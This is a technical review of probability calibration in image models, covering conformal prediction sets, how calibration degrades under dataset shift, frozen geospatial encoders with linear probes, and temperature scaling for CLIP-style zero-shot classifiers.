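Temperature scaling is a sensible default for DINOv2, while for CLIP features there is reason to try the penalty as well. In work on DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, *Variational Filtering for Bayesian Last Layers with an Independent Binary Probit Surrogate* (2026) also treats temperature scaling as the strongest low-overhead baseline for calibration. Its experiments fit $T$ on the validation images already used for model selection, so temperature scaling requires no additional labels.

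### Conformal prediction

All the methods so far adjust a probability. Conformal prediction instead outputs a set of labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. The set has one label when the model is confident and more when it is uncertain. A physician might receive "benign mole" for one image and "benign mole or melanoma" for another.

The simplest version, called LAC, works as follows for a target of 90%:

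1. For each calibration image, compute a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true class. A high score means that the model considered the right answer unlikely.
2. Sort the scores and take the one at position $\lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$ as the threshold $q$. With 999 images, this is the 900th smallest.
3. For a new image, include every class whose score is at most $q$, which means every class with a probability of at least $1-q$.

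The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true class is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% probability of being among the lowest 900. The model doesn't have to be calibrated or even accurate, though a poor model produces large prediction sets. The calibration and test data must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, and the guarantee can fail if the test images differ systematically from the calibration images.

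The guarantee also holds only on average over all images. The prediction sets could contain the correct class for 99% of images from easy classes but only 50% from a difficult one. Adaptive methods try to reduce this problem by giving uncertain images larger sets. Adaptive Prediction Sets (APS) ranks the classes by probability and scores each class by the total probability of the classes ranked above it, plus a random fraction of its own. Regularized Adaptive Prediction Sets (RAPS) adds a penalty for classes far down the ranking, which keeps the sets smaller.

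Fillioux and colleagues tested the three methods on linear probes for 17 vision foundation models, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. More accurate models produced smaller prediction sets. LAC gave the smallest sets and APS by far the largest, but APS covered individual classes more evenly.

They also compared these models with a ViT trained on ImageNet in the ordinary supervised way. Its accuracy was 76.1%, almost the same as the 75.8% of MetaCLIP, a relative of CLIP. APS needed an average of 38.8 labels per image for the supervised ViT but only 9.4 for MetaCLIP. With LAC, the averages were 2.36 and 2.39. The difference under APS suggests that the supervised model spread more probability over unlikely classes. The two models also trained on very different amounts of data, so the comparison doesn't show that the type of pretraining was responsible.

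Calibrating the models first made the APS sets larger. The table lists the average number of labels per set on ImageNet before and after scaling with $T = 1.1$.

| Encoder | ECE | LAC | APS | RAPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, base | 0.029 → 0.018 | 1.36 → 1.36 | 7.50 → 10.46 | 1.67 → 1.77 |
| DINOv2, giant | 0.037 → 0.021 | 1.18 → 1.18 | 4.08 → 5.69 | 1.44 → 1.50 |
| CLIP, ViT-B | 0.027 → 0.016 | 3.03 → 3.01 | 9.50 → 11.11 | 3.73 → 3.53 |
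| MetaCLIP | 0.026 → 0.020 | 2.39 → 2.40 | 9.43 → 11.31 | 2.84 → 2.84 |

APS sets grew by 17% to 43% across all eight encoders for which Fillioux and colleagues report this comparison. LAC sets hardly changed, and RAPS sets grew for five encoders and shrank for two. A temperature above 1 moves probability from the top class to the hundreds of unlikely ones. APS adds up probabilities, so it must include more of these classes to reach its threshold.

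After scaling, the larger APS sets covered the worst-covered class more often for seven of the eight encoders. With the giant DINOv2, coverage of that class rose from 46% to 48%. Fillioux and colleagues consider somewhat larger sets acceptable in critical applications such as medical diagnosis, where missing a rare class may be worse than listing an extra one.

Calibration may not enlarge the APS sets of underconfident models. Every temperature in the comparison was above 1 because the probes were overconfident. When Fillioux and colleagues varied $T$ for CLIP, the APS sets grew steadily as $T$ rose. An underconfident classifier such as Hekler and colleagues' ConvNeXt needs a $T$ below 1, so calibration should shrink its APS sets, although Fillioux and colleagues did not test such a model.

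## Does calibration hold when the data change?

Calibration usually gets worse when the test data differ from the training data. Accuracy falls more than confidence does, so the model becomes more overconfident. Models that are underconfident on clean images can look like exceptions, because the shift first cancels their underconfidence. Recalibrating such a model on clean images removes that underconfidence in advance, so under a strong shift its calibration can be worse than it would have been without recalibration.

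### Early results on task-specific networks

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, 2019) measured how calibration changes as test data move away from the training data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, to the test images at five severity levels. They also trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements, using the Criteo dataset of 37 million examples. To shift these data, they replaced a growing share of the categorical features with random values.

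The study compared each network's ordinary confidence with temperature scaling fitted on clean data and with two methods that average many predictions. Dropout averages predictions from one network with different random parts switched off each time, while the ensemble averages predictions from ten networks trained from different random starting weights. The table gives the median ECE over all shifted versions of each test set, followed by the upper quartile, which a quarter of the versions exceeded.

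| Data | Unscaled | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.037 / 0.110 |
| ImageNet | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.032 / 0.053 |
| Criteo | 0.097 / 0.135 | 0.113 / 0.149 | 0.085 / 0.116 | 0.100 / 0.141 |

Temperature scaling helped on both image datasets but left a large calibration error. Its median ECE on distorted ImageNet was 0.072, compared with about 0.02 for the temperature-scaled networks that Guo and colleagues tested on clean images. Ensembles did much better on ImageNet. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks. Single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under moderate or strong shift, so the ensemble's advantage did not come from its size alone.

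On Criteo, temperature scaling made calibration worse. Ovadia and colleagues do not report the fitted temperature, but it was probably below 1, because a temperature above 1 should have reduced the error if the predictions on the shifted data were overconfident, as is usual. A temperature below 1 would also fit their training method. They trained the network on each example only once, so it had little chance to become overconfident on its training data.

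Confidence was least reliable when the correct class was not one the network had been trained on. Ovadia and colleagues trained networks to recognise ten classes of bacteria from DNA sequences, then tested them on data that also included sequences from 60 other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

A shift can also harm calibration when the images don't look distorted. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) trains a ResNet-50 to recognize broad categories from some of their subtypes, then tests it on other subtypes, much like learning "dog" from some breeds and being tested on others. Temperature scaling, fitted on the familiar subtypes, lowered ECE on the unfamiliar ones from 0.217 to 0.178 on one dataset and from 0.193 to 0.083 on another. Across the datasets, ECE remained 0.07 to 0.17 higher on the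 unfamiliar subtypes than on the familiar ones.

### Slower decay in ViT and MLP-Mixer

Minderer and colleagues repeated this kind of test on the newer image models in their 2021 comparison. They used 75 corrupted versions of ImageNet, the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R and two other sets of uncorrupted images:

- ImageNet-V2 is a new test set whose creators closely followed the original collection procedure.
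- ImageNet-A contains images that people can classify but that its creators selected because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong.

ECE and classification error generally rose with corruption severity. ECE rose more slowly in ViT and MLP-Mixer than in the other families, both before and after temperature scaling. Larger models tended to have slightly higher ECE than smaller models of the same family on clean images, but in most families they had lower ECE under strong corruption.

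Minderer and colleagues also found that results on clean data were a useful guide to results on shifted data. If no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated than a given model on clean ImageNet, none was on the other datasets either. Ovadia and colleagues had concluded that better calibration on clean data does not usually carry over, but they compared calibration methods applied to the same kind of network, whereas Minderer and colleagues compared families of networks. An encoder that does well on clean images may therefore still do well on other datasets, even though a temperature that works well on clean images is a poor guide to calibration elsewhere.

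The ECE of one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, fell rather than rose as the corruption became more severe. These models were strongly underconfident on clean images. After temperature scaling, their ECE rose with severity, as it did for the other families. Minderer and colleagues concluded that EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was not better calibrated in general, and that its low confidence just happened to match its accuracy on badly corrupted images.

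### How underconfidence can look like robustness

Hekler and colleagues found the same pattern in ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, the three newer models that were underconfident on clean ImageNet. They tested these models and the older ResNet, ViT and Swin on ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and 95 corrupted versions of ImageNet (19 kinds of corruption at five levels). They fitted all post-hoc methods on clean images.

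As corruption became more severe, ECE rose in the older models and fell in the newer ones. On ImageNet-V2, it rose by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer ones. On ImageNet-A, calibration became much worse in the older models but changed little in the newer ones. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the older models because they include a ResNet-50, and the images were chosen because that architecture misclassified them.

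At the two highest corruption levels, every post-hoc recalibration method raised EVA's ECE. Temperature scaling raised it by 0.018 at level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5.

An example with invented numbers explains both results. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 0.86 and a mean confidence of 0.77 on clean images. On shifted images, its accuracy falls by 0.10 but its confidence falls by only 0.05.

| | Accuracy | Confidence, raw | Signed gap, raw | Confidence, recalibrated | Signed gap, recalibrated |
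|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.86 | 0.77 | −0.09 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Shifted images | 0.76 | 0.72 | −0.04 | 0.81 | +0.05 |

Under shift, the raw model's confidence does not fall enough to match its loss of accuracy, just as in an overconfident model. This error partly cancels the model's original underconfidence, so the gap shrinks from −0.09 to −0.04 and calibration seems to improve. Recalibration removes only the underconfidence, so the gap on shifted images becomes +0.05.

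We can work out when recalibration helps. Let $b$ be the signed gap on clean images and $s$ the amount by which the shift raises it. If recalibration changes the mean confidence by the same amount on clean and shifted images, the gaps on the shifted images are

$$\text{raw gap} = b + s, \qquad \text{recalibrated gap} = s.$$

For an overconfident model, $b$ and $s$ are both positive, so recalibration always reduces the gap. For an underconfident model, $b$ is negative, and recalibration helps only if $s$ is less than half the size of $b$. In the example, $s$ is 0.05 and half the size of $b$ is 0.045, so recalibration slightly widens the gap. Once $s$ exceeds the size of $b$, recalibration widens the gap by the full size of $b$.

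This simple account agrees with most of Hekler and colleagues' findings. Recalibration improved the calibration of ResNet and ViT on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, as expected for overconfident models. ConvNeXt had an ECE of 0.094 on clean images, so recalibration should help it as long as the shift raises its gap by less than 0.047. Recalibration did help on ImageNet-V2, where the gap rose by 0.022 to 0.037 if the model stayed underconfident throughout. It made ConvNeXt's calibration worse on the harder ImageNet-A, and EVA's worse even on ImageNet-V2.

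The ImageNet-V2 figures also give reason to doubt that the newer models are much more robust. Hekler and colleagues write that shifts moved the newer models towards overconfidence less than the older ones. But a fall in ECE in an underconfident model and a rise in an overconfident one both mean a shift towards overconfidence. The signed gap rose by at least 0.022 to 0.037 in the newer models and by 0.016 to 0.051 in the older ones. These ranges overlap, so on this dataset the two groups may have differed mainly in their calibration before the shift.

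There is some evidence that the newer models have a real calibration advantage under stronger shifts. They had a lower ECE than the older models on severely shifted images even after recalibration, which removes their initial advantage. They are also more accurate, and Minderer and colleagues found that more accurate models tend to be better calibrated under shift.

The choice among post-hoc methods matters less as the shift grows. Isotonic regression and splines beat temperature scaling on clean ImageNet, but their lead narrowed as the shift became more severe, and temperature scaling beat both for ViT at the highest severity. Flexible methods fit the relationship between confidence and accuracy on clean data more closely, which helps little once that relationship has changed.

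### Frozen encoders for satellite images

A larger study of frozen encoders found much less robustness. In *Beyond Accuracy* (August 2026), Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues tested eight geospatial foundation models, which are pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and seven general encoders pretrained on ordinary photographs. The baseline was a sixteenth encoder with random filters and no pretraining. They trained a linear probe on each encoder for four classification datasets with 10 to 45 classes, such as types of land cover.

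They then added simulated clouds and shadows, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five levels each. Cloud cover ranged from about 20% of the image to all of it. The table shows averages over the four datasets.

| Test images | Accuracy, all 16 encoders | ECE, geospatial | ECE, general |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Motion blur, level 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
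| Cloud, level 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Cloud, level 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, level 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |

The geospatial and general models were equally well calibrated on clean images. Under corruption, almost every encoder became overconfident, and the geospatial models had the higher average ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity. The difference remained on the two datasets where every encoder received the same colour images. Under level-3 cloud, the geospatial models had an ECE of 0.44 on these datasets, compared with 0.25 for the general models. The extra spectral bands that some encoders received on the other two datasets therefore do not explain the difference.

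Results on clean images were a poor predictor of which encoder would be best calibrated under shift. Lehmann and colleagues compared rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. They found a τ of 0.07 between ECE on clean images and ECE under level-3 cloud. Accuracy rankings changed less, with a τ of 0.39. These values are imprecise because there were only 16 encoders, but agreement with the clean ranking weakened with severity for all three corruptions. The encoders also had similar clean ECEs, mostly between 0.02 and 0.05, so part of the clean ranking may have been noise.

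Calibration was also unreliable when labels were scarce. Lehmann and colleagues trained the probes on 1% to 75% of the available data. The rankings from the smallest and largest amounts agreed well for accuracy (τ = 0.75) but poorly for ECE (τ = 0.28), and ECE was worst with the least data. This matters because developers promote geospatial foundation models partly for needing few labels.

The problem also occurred in segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. On five segmentation datasets, the strongest motion blur multiplied ECE by 4.8 on average for geospatial models and by 3.5 for general encoders. People choosing a model are unlikely to learn this from published results. Lehmann and colleagues reviewed 152 papers that introduce geospatial foundation models, and none reported a calibration measure.

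### A possible explanation in the encoders' outputs

Lehmann and colleagues suspect that the outputs of geospatial encoders change too little when images are corrupted. A linear probe takes only those outputs as input, so if they are much the same for a cloudy image as for a clear one, its confidence is unlikely to fall.

To test this, they used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares an encoder's outputs for clean images with its outputs for corrupted versions of the same images:

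$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

The matrices $X$ and $Y$ hold the clean and corrupted outputs, with one row per image and each column shifted to mean zero. The norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if corruption leaves the images in the same arrangement relative to one another, and close to 0 if the new arrangement is unrelated to the old one.

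| Under corruption | Geospatial | General |
|---|---|---|
| CKA between clean and corrupted outputs | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Correlation between an image's displacement and the probe's confidence | −0.07 | −0.17 |
| Share of images that moved far but got a confident wrong answer | 14% | 6% |

In the general encoders, images whose representations moved further tended to get lower confidence, but this link was almost absent in the geospatial encoders. CKA correlated positively with the rise in ECE in all 15 combinations of corruption and severity (median correlation 0.39), although only six of the correlations were individually statistically significant.

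Lehmann and colleagues present this as a hypothesis because the evidence is correlational. Panopticon, a geospatial model built to accept images from any sensor, is a counterexample, since it had a high CKA (0.79) but made the fewest confident errors of this kind. The two groups of encoders also differ in architecture, size and training recipe. For instance, pretraining on ordinary photographs often includes deliberately blurred or recoloured images, which could teach an encoder to register such changes.

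CKA is also limited as a measure because it ignores rotations and any displacement that all images share, so a high value does not mean that the outputs stayed where they were. If they had, the probe's predictions would not have changed and accuracy would not have collapsed. A more complete explanation would have to account for why the outputs move far enough to change the predictions but not in a direction that lowers confidence. Testing the role of pretraining would require encoders that differ only in their pretraining images.

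### Temperature scaling, ensembles and a Gaussian process

Temperature scaling hardly changed the average ECE. Under level-3 cloud, it rose from 0.400 to 0.403 for the geospatial models and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the general encoders. Individual models changed more, some for the better and some for the worse, as in the case of six of the encoders.

| Encoder | Clean ECE | ECE under level-3 cloud | Change from temperature scaling, level 3 | Change, level 5 |
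|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-Tiny | 0.064 | 0.09 | +0.069 | +0.083 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.039 | 0.30 | +0.044 | +0.047 |
| DOFA-Base | 0.039 | 0.26 | +0.043 | +0.058 |
| Panopticon | 0.023 | 0.23 | +0.027 | +0.039 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.030 | 0.27 | −0.025 | −0.026 |
| Prithvi | 0.062 | 0.59 | −0.066 | −0.057 |

In these six encoders, the change under level-3 cloud is close to the clean ECE, as expected from the simple account above. Temperature scaling adds or removes roughly the amount of confidence that was wrong on clean images, so it harms encoders that were underconfident on those images and helps those that were overconfident. This rule does not fit every encoder. ConvNeXt-L, for example, had a clean ECE of 0.048 but changed by only 0.003, perhaps because it was overconfident on some datasets and underconfident on others.

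Comparing encoders' ECE before temperature scaling can be misleading. Swin-Tiny had the highest ECE of all the encoders on clean images and the lowest under level-3 cloud. Much of this apparent robustness probably came from underconfidence that offset the overconfidence caused by cloud, since temperature scaling raised its ECE under cloud from 0.09 to about 0.16. That was still lower than any other encoder's ECE under the same cloud after scaling, so this offset cannot be the whole explanation.

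Ensembles did little to improve calibration here, unlike in the earlier ImageNet results. An ensemble of five linear probes lowered ECE under level-3 cloud by about 0.02 on average. Ovadia and colleagues averaged ten complete networks, which can learn different features and therefore give different predictions on unfamiliar images. The five linear probes all use the same features from one frozen encoder, so their errors are probably similar.

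Lehmann and colleagues also replaced the linear probe with a Gaussian process, a classifier that keeps a probability distribution over many possible functions instead of choosing one. The Gaussian process roughly halved ECE under heavy cloud at similar accuracy. But it raised ECE on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108, took more computation to train, and gave unstable results until they changed its design.

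### Abstention on shifted images

Poor calibration would matter less if users could avoid most errors by ignoring the least confident predictions. Lehmann and colleagues tested this by discarding the least confident 10% of predictions and measuring the accuracy of the rest. This raised accuracy on clean images, but the gain shrank towards zero as corruption became more severe and turned slightly negative for a few encoders.

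A second measure compares the model's ranking of its predictions by confidence with an ideal ranking, in which all errors come last, across every possible share of discarded predictions. The excess error over the ideal ranking was 0.038 on clean images and 0.187 under level-3 cloud. Poor ranking is harder to fix than overconfidence because temperature scaling changes the confidences but largely preserves their order. Even with a temperature fitted on cloudy images, the user would not know which predictions to distrust.

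### Why the two studies reach different conclusions

Hekler and colleagues describe newer models as robust to shift, but Lehmann and colleagues found that nearly all encoders failed. The two studies' set-ups differ in several ways.

| | Hekler and colleagues | Lehmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Six complete networks trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet | 16 frozen encoders with linear probes |
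| Calibration on clean images | Newer models clearly underconfident | Average ECE of 0.02 to 0.06 |
| Task | Everyday photographs | Satellite and aerial images |
| Shift | Common corruptions, a new test set, deliberately hard images | Clouds, sensor noise, motion blur |

Differences in calibration on clean data probably explain much of the disagreement. A model that is underconfident on clean data, with a gap of −0.09, can undergo a moderate shift before it becomes overconfident, but most of the encoders did not start out underconfident. ConvNeXt and BEiT seem to have lost their underconfidence when Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned them on skin images, and corruption then raised their ECE too, so the failure can occur even when the encoder is not frozen.

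Severity also matters because an overconfident model's ECE can't exceed its error rate, which rises as the images degrade. Level-3 cloud reduced average accuracy to 0.34, so ECE could have been as high as 0.66. Level 3 doesn't represent the same severity in the two studies.

Hekler and colleagues attribute the newer models' robustness to extensive pretraining on similar images. The satellite results count against this as a general rule, because encoders pretrained on satellite and aerial images did worse under shift than those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

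Unlike the previous two studies, *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, by Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, directly compares foundation models with task-specific networks on the same tasks. They trained some classifiers from scratch and fine-tuned others from foundation models, including DINOv2 and CLIP. The eight tasks involve realistic shifts, such as mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different stain and wildlife photographs from new locations.

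The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated than the networks trained from scratch, both on familiar data and under shift. They remained better even when a post-hoc method designed for shifts was applied to the networks trained from scratch. A further experiment indicated that the advantage came from pretraining, not from the foundation models' larger size. These findings are compatible with the satellite results, since a model can be better calibrated than a task-specific network and still be badly overconfident. Among the 16 encoders, the baseline with random filters had the highest ECE under level-3 cloud, at 0.65.

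### Trading clean calibration for calibration under shift

If the shift raises the signed gap, no single temperature can bring the gap to zero on both clean and shifted images. In the illustrative example, the gap rises by 0.05. A constant adjustment could split this rise into a gap of −0.025 on clean images and +0.025 on shifted ones.

Several remedies seem to improve calibration under shift by giving up some calibration on clean data. *Post-hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios* (2020) proposes distorting the calibration images before fitting the post-hoc method, which should lower confidence. This works best if the distortions resemble the real shift. Roschewitz and colleagues instead added photographs of textures, unrelated to any of the tasks, to the calibration set. About one texture for every ten ordinary calibration images was usually a good compromise. This improved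 temperature scaling under shift, both for networks trained from scratch and for fine-tuned foundation models, but sometimes made calibration on clean data considerably worse.

Training methods that lower confidence have a similar effect. Without post-hoc calibration, label smoothing combined with a penalty on confident predictions gave the lowest ECE under shift on most tasks, and on two of them it halved the ECE of networks trained from scratch. Roschewitz and colleagues found that such training had no consistent benefit once they applied a post-hoc method, and that it often worsened the fine-tuned models' calibration on clean images.

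Averaging three classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models gave the best results overall. Scaling each classifier before averaging gave better calibration under shift, while scaling the average gave better calibration on clean data. Because averaging lowers confidence, the average of calibrated classifiers tends to be underconfident on clean images, which leaves some margin before a shift makes it overconfident. Adding textures to the calibration set often made these ensembles worse, perhaps because it lowered their confidence further.

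With labelled images from the new conditions, one can measure the effect of the shift instead of guessing how large it will be. About 50 images are enough to reveal a gap as large as the 0.40 that geospatial models showed under cloud, but reliably detecting a gap of 0.05 takes about 1,000. With enough labelled images, one can also fit a new temperature. When no labels are available, Lehmann and colleagues suggest monitoring the encoder's outputs for signs of unfamiliar images instead of relying on confidence, though they have not tested whether this improves calibration.

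## Are zero-shot image-text models such as CLIP calibrated?

Zero-shot image-text models are not reliably calibrated as released. OpenAI's original CLIP models are fairly close to calibrated, but many later models are overconfident. Fitting a single temperature removes most of the error, and the same temperature usually works for other images, class names and prompts, so users need to fit it only once per model. Some methods of adapting a model to a task can make it overconfident again.

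### How the scale sets CLIP's confidence

CLIP scores each class by the similarity between the image and the class name. It uses cosine similarity, which measures how closely the output vectors of its two encoders point in the same direction, from −1 to 1. The user writes a prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the logit of class $c$ for an image $x$ is

$$z_c = s \cdot \frac{E_{\text{im}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{text}}(c)}{\lVert E_{\text{im}}(x)\rVert\,\lVert E_{\text{text}}(c)\rVert}$$

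where $E_{\text{im}}$ and $E_{\text{text}}$ are the encoders' outputs and $s$ is the learned scale. Levine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Calibration in the Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, give its standard value as 100.

Suppose an image has similarities of 0.30, 0.25 and 0.20 to three class names. The confidence depends almost entirely on the scale:

| Scale $s$ | Temperature $T$ | Confidence |
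|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 0.96 |

CLIP's confidence depends on its scale $s$ and the temperature $T$ only through the ratio $s/T$, so temperature scaling is equivalent to correcting the scale. When there are many classes, confidence can be high only if the scale is large. At scale 1, even an image with a similarity of 1 to one class name and −1 to 999 others would have a confidence of $e^2/(e^2+999)$, or about 0.007.

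CLIP's confidence also depends on the list of class names. If the user adds a fourth name with a similarity of 0.29, the confidence at scale 100 falls from 0.993 to 0.73, although the image and the best match are the same. Softmax makes the probabilities of the listed names sum to 1, so CLIP can be very confident about an image that belongs to none of the classes.

Pretraining fits the scale to the task of matching images with their captions, so a scale of 100 may or may not suit classification.

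### Why the published results disagree

Different studies have described CLIP as well calibrated, overconfident or underconfident. Minderer and colleagues tested two of OpenAI's checkpoints on ImageNet, one based on ResNet-50 and one on ViT-B/32, and found them well calibrated compared with other models of similar accuracy. This does not mean that their calibration error was negligible.

Vishniakov and colleagues instead used models from OpenCLIP, an open-source project that trains CLIP models on public data. These models were trained on the 400-million-pair and 2-billion-pair versions of LAION, a collection of images and text from the web.

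| Model | Pretraining data | ImageNet accuracy | ECE on ImageNet | ECE on ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 67.0% | 0.073 | 0.133 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | LAION-400M | 66.3% | 0.085 | 0.141 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 74.8% | 0.030 | 0.094 |
| ConvNeXt-Large | LAION-2B | 75.2% | 0.017 | 0.080 |
| ViT-H/14 | LAION-2B | 77.3% | 0.031 | 0.098 |
| ConvNeXt-Huge | LAION-2B | 78.6% | 0.019 | 0.090 |

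The reliability diagrams for the two base models showed overconfidence on both datasets. On ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, the base models were more accurate than supervised models of the same size but much worse calibrated. The supervised ConvNeXt-Base had an ECE of 0.028 on this set. The larger models did much better on ordinary ImageNet photographs, though they differed from the base models in pretraining data as well as size.

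Vishniakov and colleagues suggested that their results differ from Minderer and colleagues' because the two studies used different checkpoints. A larger study, *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (Tu, Deng and Gedeon, 2024), supports this explanation. It compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ImageNet classifiers. OpenAI's models and the LAION models tended to form separate clusters when plotted by accuracy and ECE, and the zero-shot models were not consistently better calibrated than the ImageNet classifiers.

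The reports of underconfidence have a different cause. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied softmax to the raw cosine similarities, which is the same as using a scale of 1. The resulting probabilities were nearly uniform, even on correctly classified images. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so a nearly uniform confidence is about 0.005, and CLIP's ECE of 0.384 on that dataset is roughly its accuracy.

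Raw similarities can make a poor model look well calibrated. Li and colleagues measured an ECE of only 0.027 for CLIP on the handwritten digits of MNIST. Nearly uniform probabilities over ten digits mean a confidence of about 0.10. Since the ECE was low, the accuracy must also have been close to 0.10, no better than guessing.

The scale of the similarities is enough to explain the flat probabilities, though Li and colleagues attribute them to CLIP's contrastive training, which teaches it to match images with texts. When they divided the similarities by 0.01, which restores the scale of 100, the calibration error was lower in several cases than with any other method they tried. Their finding therefore doesn't show that CLIP is underconfident in standard use.

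### How the pretraining data affect confidence

In their 84-model study, Tu and colleagues compared models with the same ViT-L/14 image encoder but different pretraining data. The table gives accuracy over ImageNet and six variants, such as sketches and renditions, and gives ECE on the variants only. They fitted the temperatures on ordinary ImageNet images.

| Pretraining data | Accuracy | ECE before scaling | ECE after scaling |
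|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's image-text pairs | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| CommonPool-XL, unfiltered | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| CommonPool-XL, filtered | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| LAION-2B | 0.72 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| LAION-400M | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.06 |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| DFN-2B | 0.78 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Three of these models have an accuracy of 0.72, but their ECE before temperature scaling ranges from 0.03 to 0.11. After scaling, all seven models have an ECE between 0.03 and 0.06. The pretraining data therefore seem to affect mainly the average level of confidence, which scaling can correct.

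Repetition may explain part of the difference. If Carrell and colleagues' argument about the calibration generalization gap is right, a model should become overconfident when it is trained on the same examples many times. The LAION-80M models in the study fit this pattern. They were trained on a subset of 80 million pairs and were much worse calibrated than standard ImageNet classifiers. The names of publicly released LAION-80M models indicate training on 34 billion samples, or about 425 passes over each pair on average. The names of LAION-400M models indicate 32 passes, and those of LAION-2B models about 17. Levine and colleagues also found a lower ECE with LAION-2B than with LAION-400M for all three image encoders they tested on both.

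The effect of filtering also fits this explanation. Selecting image-text pairs with a CLIP model raised ECE before scaling from 0.03 to 0.08 for CommonPool-XL, and from 0.06 to 0.11 for a smaller version of CommonPool. If training length stayed the same, the filtered models trained on fewer pairs, each repeated more often. But filtering also removes badly matched pairs, which could also make a model more confident. Repetition also cannot explain all the differences in ECE, since MetaCLIP and LAION-400M contain the same number of pairs but gave an ECE of 0.09 and 0.17. An experiment that varies only the number of passes would show how much repetition contributes.

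### One temperature for each model

Zero-shot use has the main advantage of needing no labelled examples of the target task, and fitting a temperature on such examples would undermine it. Levine and colleagues therefore tested whether one temperature could work for every use of a model. For each of nine models, they fitted $T$ on ImageNet with a single prompt, "a photo of" followed by the class name. They then applied it unchanged to CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SUN397, which contains scenes in 397 categories. The table gives the average ECE over these three datasets for five of the models.

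| Image encoder | Pretraining data | Unscaled | $T$ from ImageNet | $T$ from the target dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 0.063 | 0.022 | 0.009 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 0.067 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 0.032 | 0.024 | 0.009 |
| ResNet-50 | CC12M | 0.266 | 0.062 | 0.033 |
| ResNet-50 | YFCC15M | 0.267 | 0.076 | 0.026 |

The ImageNet temperature lowered the average ECE of all nine models. A temperature fitted on the target dataset worked even better, so labelled examples are still useful when available. The two ResNet models, which were trained on only 12 and 15 million image-text pairs, were initially far worse calibrated than the others and improved the most.

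For any one model, the best temperature was nearly the same across datasets and prompts. It was about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another, so their scales should have been about 65 and 74 instead of 100. Both models were overconfident, but to different degrees, so each model needs its own temperature. Some CLIP models may need a $T$ below 1, since the study of federated CLIP mentioned earlier found that zero-shot ECE on CIFAR images improved when $T$ was near 0.5.

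It may seem surprising that a temperature fitted with 1,000 classes also works with ten. A likely reason is that the odds between two class names don't depend on the rest of the list:

$$\log\frac{p_a}{p_b} = \frac{s}{T}\,(\mathrm{sim}_a - \mathrm{sim}_b)$$

When two names differ by 0.05 in their similarity to an image and the scale is 100, the odds in favor of the closer name are 148 to 1 at $T = 1$ and 28 to 1 at $T = 1.5$. If the fitted temperature makes such odds roughly correct for most pairs of names, the probabilities will also be roughly correct for a shorter or longer list of names.

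### Comparison with ImageNet classifiers after scaling

Tu, Deng and colleagues (2024) tested temperature scaling more broadly in *An Empirical Study Into What Matters for Calibrating Vision–Language Models*. They compared 35 image-text models with 24 ImageNet classifiers, some pretrained on larger datasets. The image-text models included CLIP, BLIP and SigLIP, which replaces CLIP's contrastive loss with a separate yes-or-no judgement for each image-text pair. They fitted temperatures on half of the ImageNet validation set and tested on the other half, on ImageNet-R, and on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings.

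Before temperature scaling, the image-text models were not reliably better calibrated than the ImageNet classifiers, some of which had a lower ECE. After scaling, the image-text models were better calibrated on all three test sets. Tu and colleagues report that the average ECE of the image-text models fell to 0.05, while the average for the ImageNet classifiers rose to 0.15. They don't specify which test set these averages describe, but it was probably one of the shifted sets, because a temperature fitted on half of the ImageNet validation set should not leave an average ECE of 0.15 on the other half.

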